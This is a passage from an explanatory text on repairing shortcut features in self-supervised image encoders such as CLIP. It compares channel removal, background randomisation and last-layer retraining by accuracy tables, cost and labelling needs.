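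Zhang and colleagues object that implicit feature modification doesn't guarantee that an encoder keeps what it has learned, and that a reconstruction loss takes too much computation at the scale of CLIP. Their own method avoids both problems, but a user has to run every image through all the encoders, so three encoders of equal size take about three times the computation of one.

### Removing text from CLIP

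Instead of adding missing features, a developer can remove an unwanted one. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text and deleted them. They then measured the accuracy of truck classifiers on the original pictures and on the same pictures with an added logo:

| Channels removed | Original pictures | Logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
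| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one channel recovered 13 of the 18 correct classifications lost because of the logo. With 5 or 10 channels removed, the logo made almost no difference, and accuracy on the original pictures didn't drop. With 20 removed, the classifier was still insensitive to the logo but got about 15 fewer of the 400 original pictures right than the unmodified model, presumably because some of those channels also carried information about trucks.

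The experiment confirms that CLIP's response to text caused the failure, but it doesn't show that the encoder had to be repaired. CLIP without the text channels still classified 85% of the trucks correctly, so the representation contains plenty of information about trucks. A developer could probably also have fixed the failure by pasting logos onto labelled trucks of every class and refitting the readout on the unmodified encoder, since the logo would then no longer have predicted "garbage truck". Kauffmann and colleagues did not compare the two repairs.

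They also tested the modified encoder only on trucks. Reading a road sign requires at least some of the channels they removed. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP's sensitivity to characters was correlated with better answers to questions about text in pictures, so removing that sensitivity would probably make those answers worse.

### Randomising the background

A developer can also make an unwanted feature useless during training. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does this for backgrounds. One program finds the object named by the class label, another traces its outline, and an image generator creates four new backgrounds around it, such as a lake or a forest. The encoder then trains with a SimCLR loss in which the two views show the same object on different backgrounds.

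In the two-feature example, this lowers the background's correlation $r$ across views, so that only the object helps to match the views. The team then fine-tunes the network with Group DRO.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation over three runs. NICO++ contains objects photographed in different contexts.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 ± 0.5% | 61.3 ± 3.4% | 74.9 ± 1.8% |
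| Group DRO | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 76.1 ± 1.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 ± 0.4% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 87.3 ± 3.9% |
| Background randomisation | 92.5 ± 0.3% | 81.7 ± 2.2% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, the new method and last-layer retraining perform about equally well. Last-layer retraining takes much less compute and was enough there, which suggests that the ordinary encoders already represented the objects well. On MetaShift, the new method leads by 8.9 points, so changing the encoder probably helped. Some of that lead may come from the additional images, since two other methods that construct new training images also reached about 78%.

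On Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues tested the effect of the generated images separately from that of contrastive training. Using the images only for Group DRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, lower than Group DRO without them. Contrastive training that paired images of the same bird on different backgrounds raised it to 92.5%.

The contrastive loss uses no labels, but the full method needs class labels to find the objects and group labels for Group DRO. The network also starts from ImageNet weights. The method improves an encoder for a known task with a known shortcut, and a developer who doesn't yet know the task can't decide what counts as background.

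### Where to make the repair

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the unsupervised model. If developers correct only the readouts, they have to repeat the work for every new task, and users who don't know about the flaw won't correct it. Large models are expensive to retrain and new versions appear only at intervals, so a known flaw can persist for a long time. Repairing the model while building it would benefit all later readouts.

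This argument is strongest for features that no plausible task needs, such as the noise that a blur layer removes from product images. It is weaker for text, faces and backgrounds. Li and colleagues point out that deleting the backgrounds from Colorful-Moving-MNIST would help digit classification but ruin background classification.

Adding features to the representation is less risky than removing them, because a readout can give an unneeded feature a weight of zero. Adding features is still not a complete repair, because the readout must learn from the labelled data which features to ignore, as in Shi and colleagues' collages.

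The repairs also differ in what they demand from a developer:

| Repair | Labels | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Class and group labels for a small balanced set, for each task | Minutes, once the representations exist | Can't recover a suppressed feature |
| Implicit feature modification | None | A new training run, with no extra work per step | Small gains on realistic images |
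| Added inpainting | None | A new training run with a decoder | Keeps shortcuts too |
| Training in stages | None | Several encoders, in training and in use | Depends on the clusters |
| Channel removal | None for training, but someone must identify the channels | Very little | Harms tasks that need the removed feature |
| Background randomisation | Class and group labels | Image generation and retraining | Harms tasks that need the background |

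Retraining the last layer takes far less computing time than any method that trains a new encoder. After computing the representations once, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor. A full run of Barlow Twins took about 4,000 processor-hours. Someone with only a few tasks would need a strong reason to retrain the encoder.

Labeling may be the harder part. The developer has to know what the shortcut is and find examples where it gives the wrong answer, and the smallest group limits the size of the whole balanced set. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reduced the need for labels by giving more weight to held-out examples that the original classifier gets wrong, but this still requires the data to include some examples where the shortcut fails.

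Channel removal has elements of both approaches. It changes the encoder but requires no retraining, so each user could keep the original CLIP and switch off the text channels only for tasks in which text is misleading. For example, the channels would be off for the truck classifier but on for a sign reader. This gives up the advantage of a single repair for everyone, but each task keeps the features it needs.

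For the COVID-19 classifier, a fully balanced set is impossible, because none of the NIH patients had the disease. The developers could instead refit the readout on the 440 GitHub training images alone. The difference between the two collections could then no longer predict the diagnosis, although annotations might still differ between sick and healthy patients within the GitHub collection. If the false-alarm rate on new GitHub images fell well below 40% and the classifier still detected most cases, PubMedCLIP's representation would be adequate for this task. Otherwise, the developers would need to check whether 440 images were too few before attributing the failure to the encoder.
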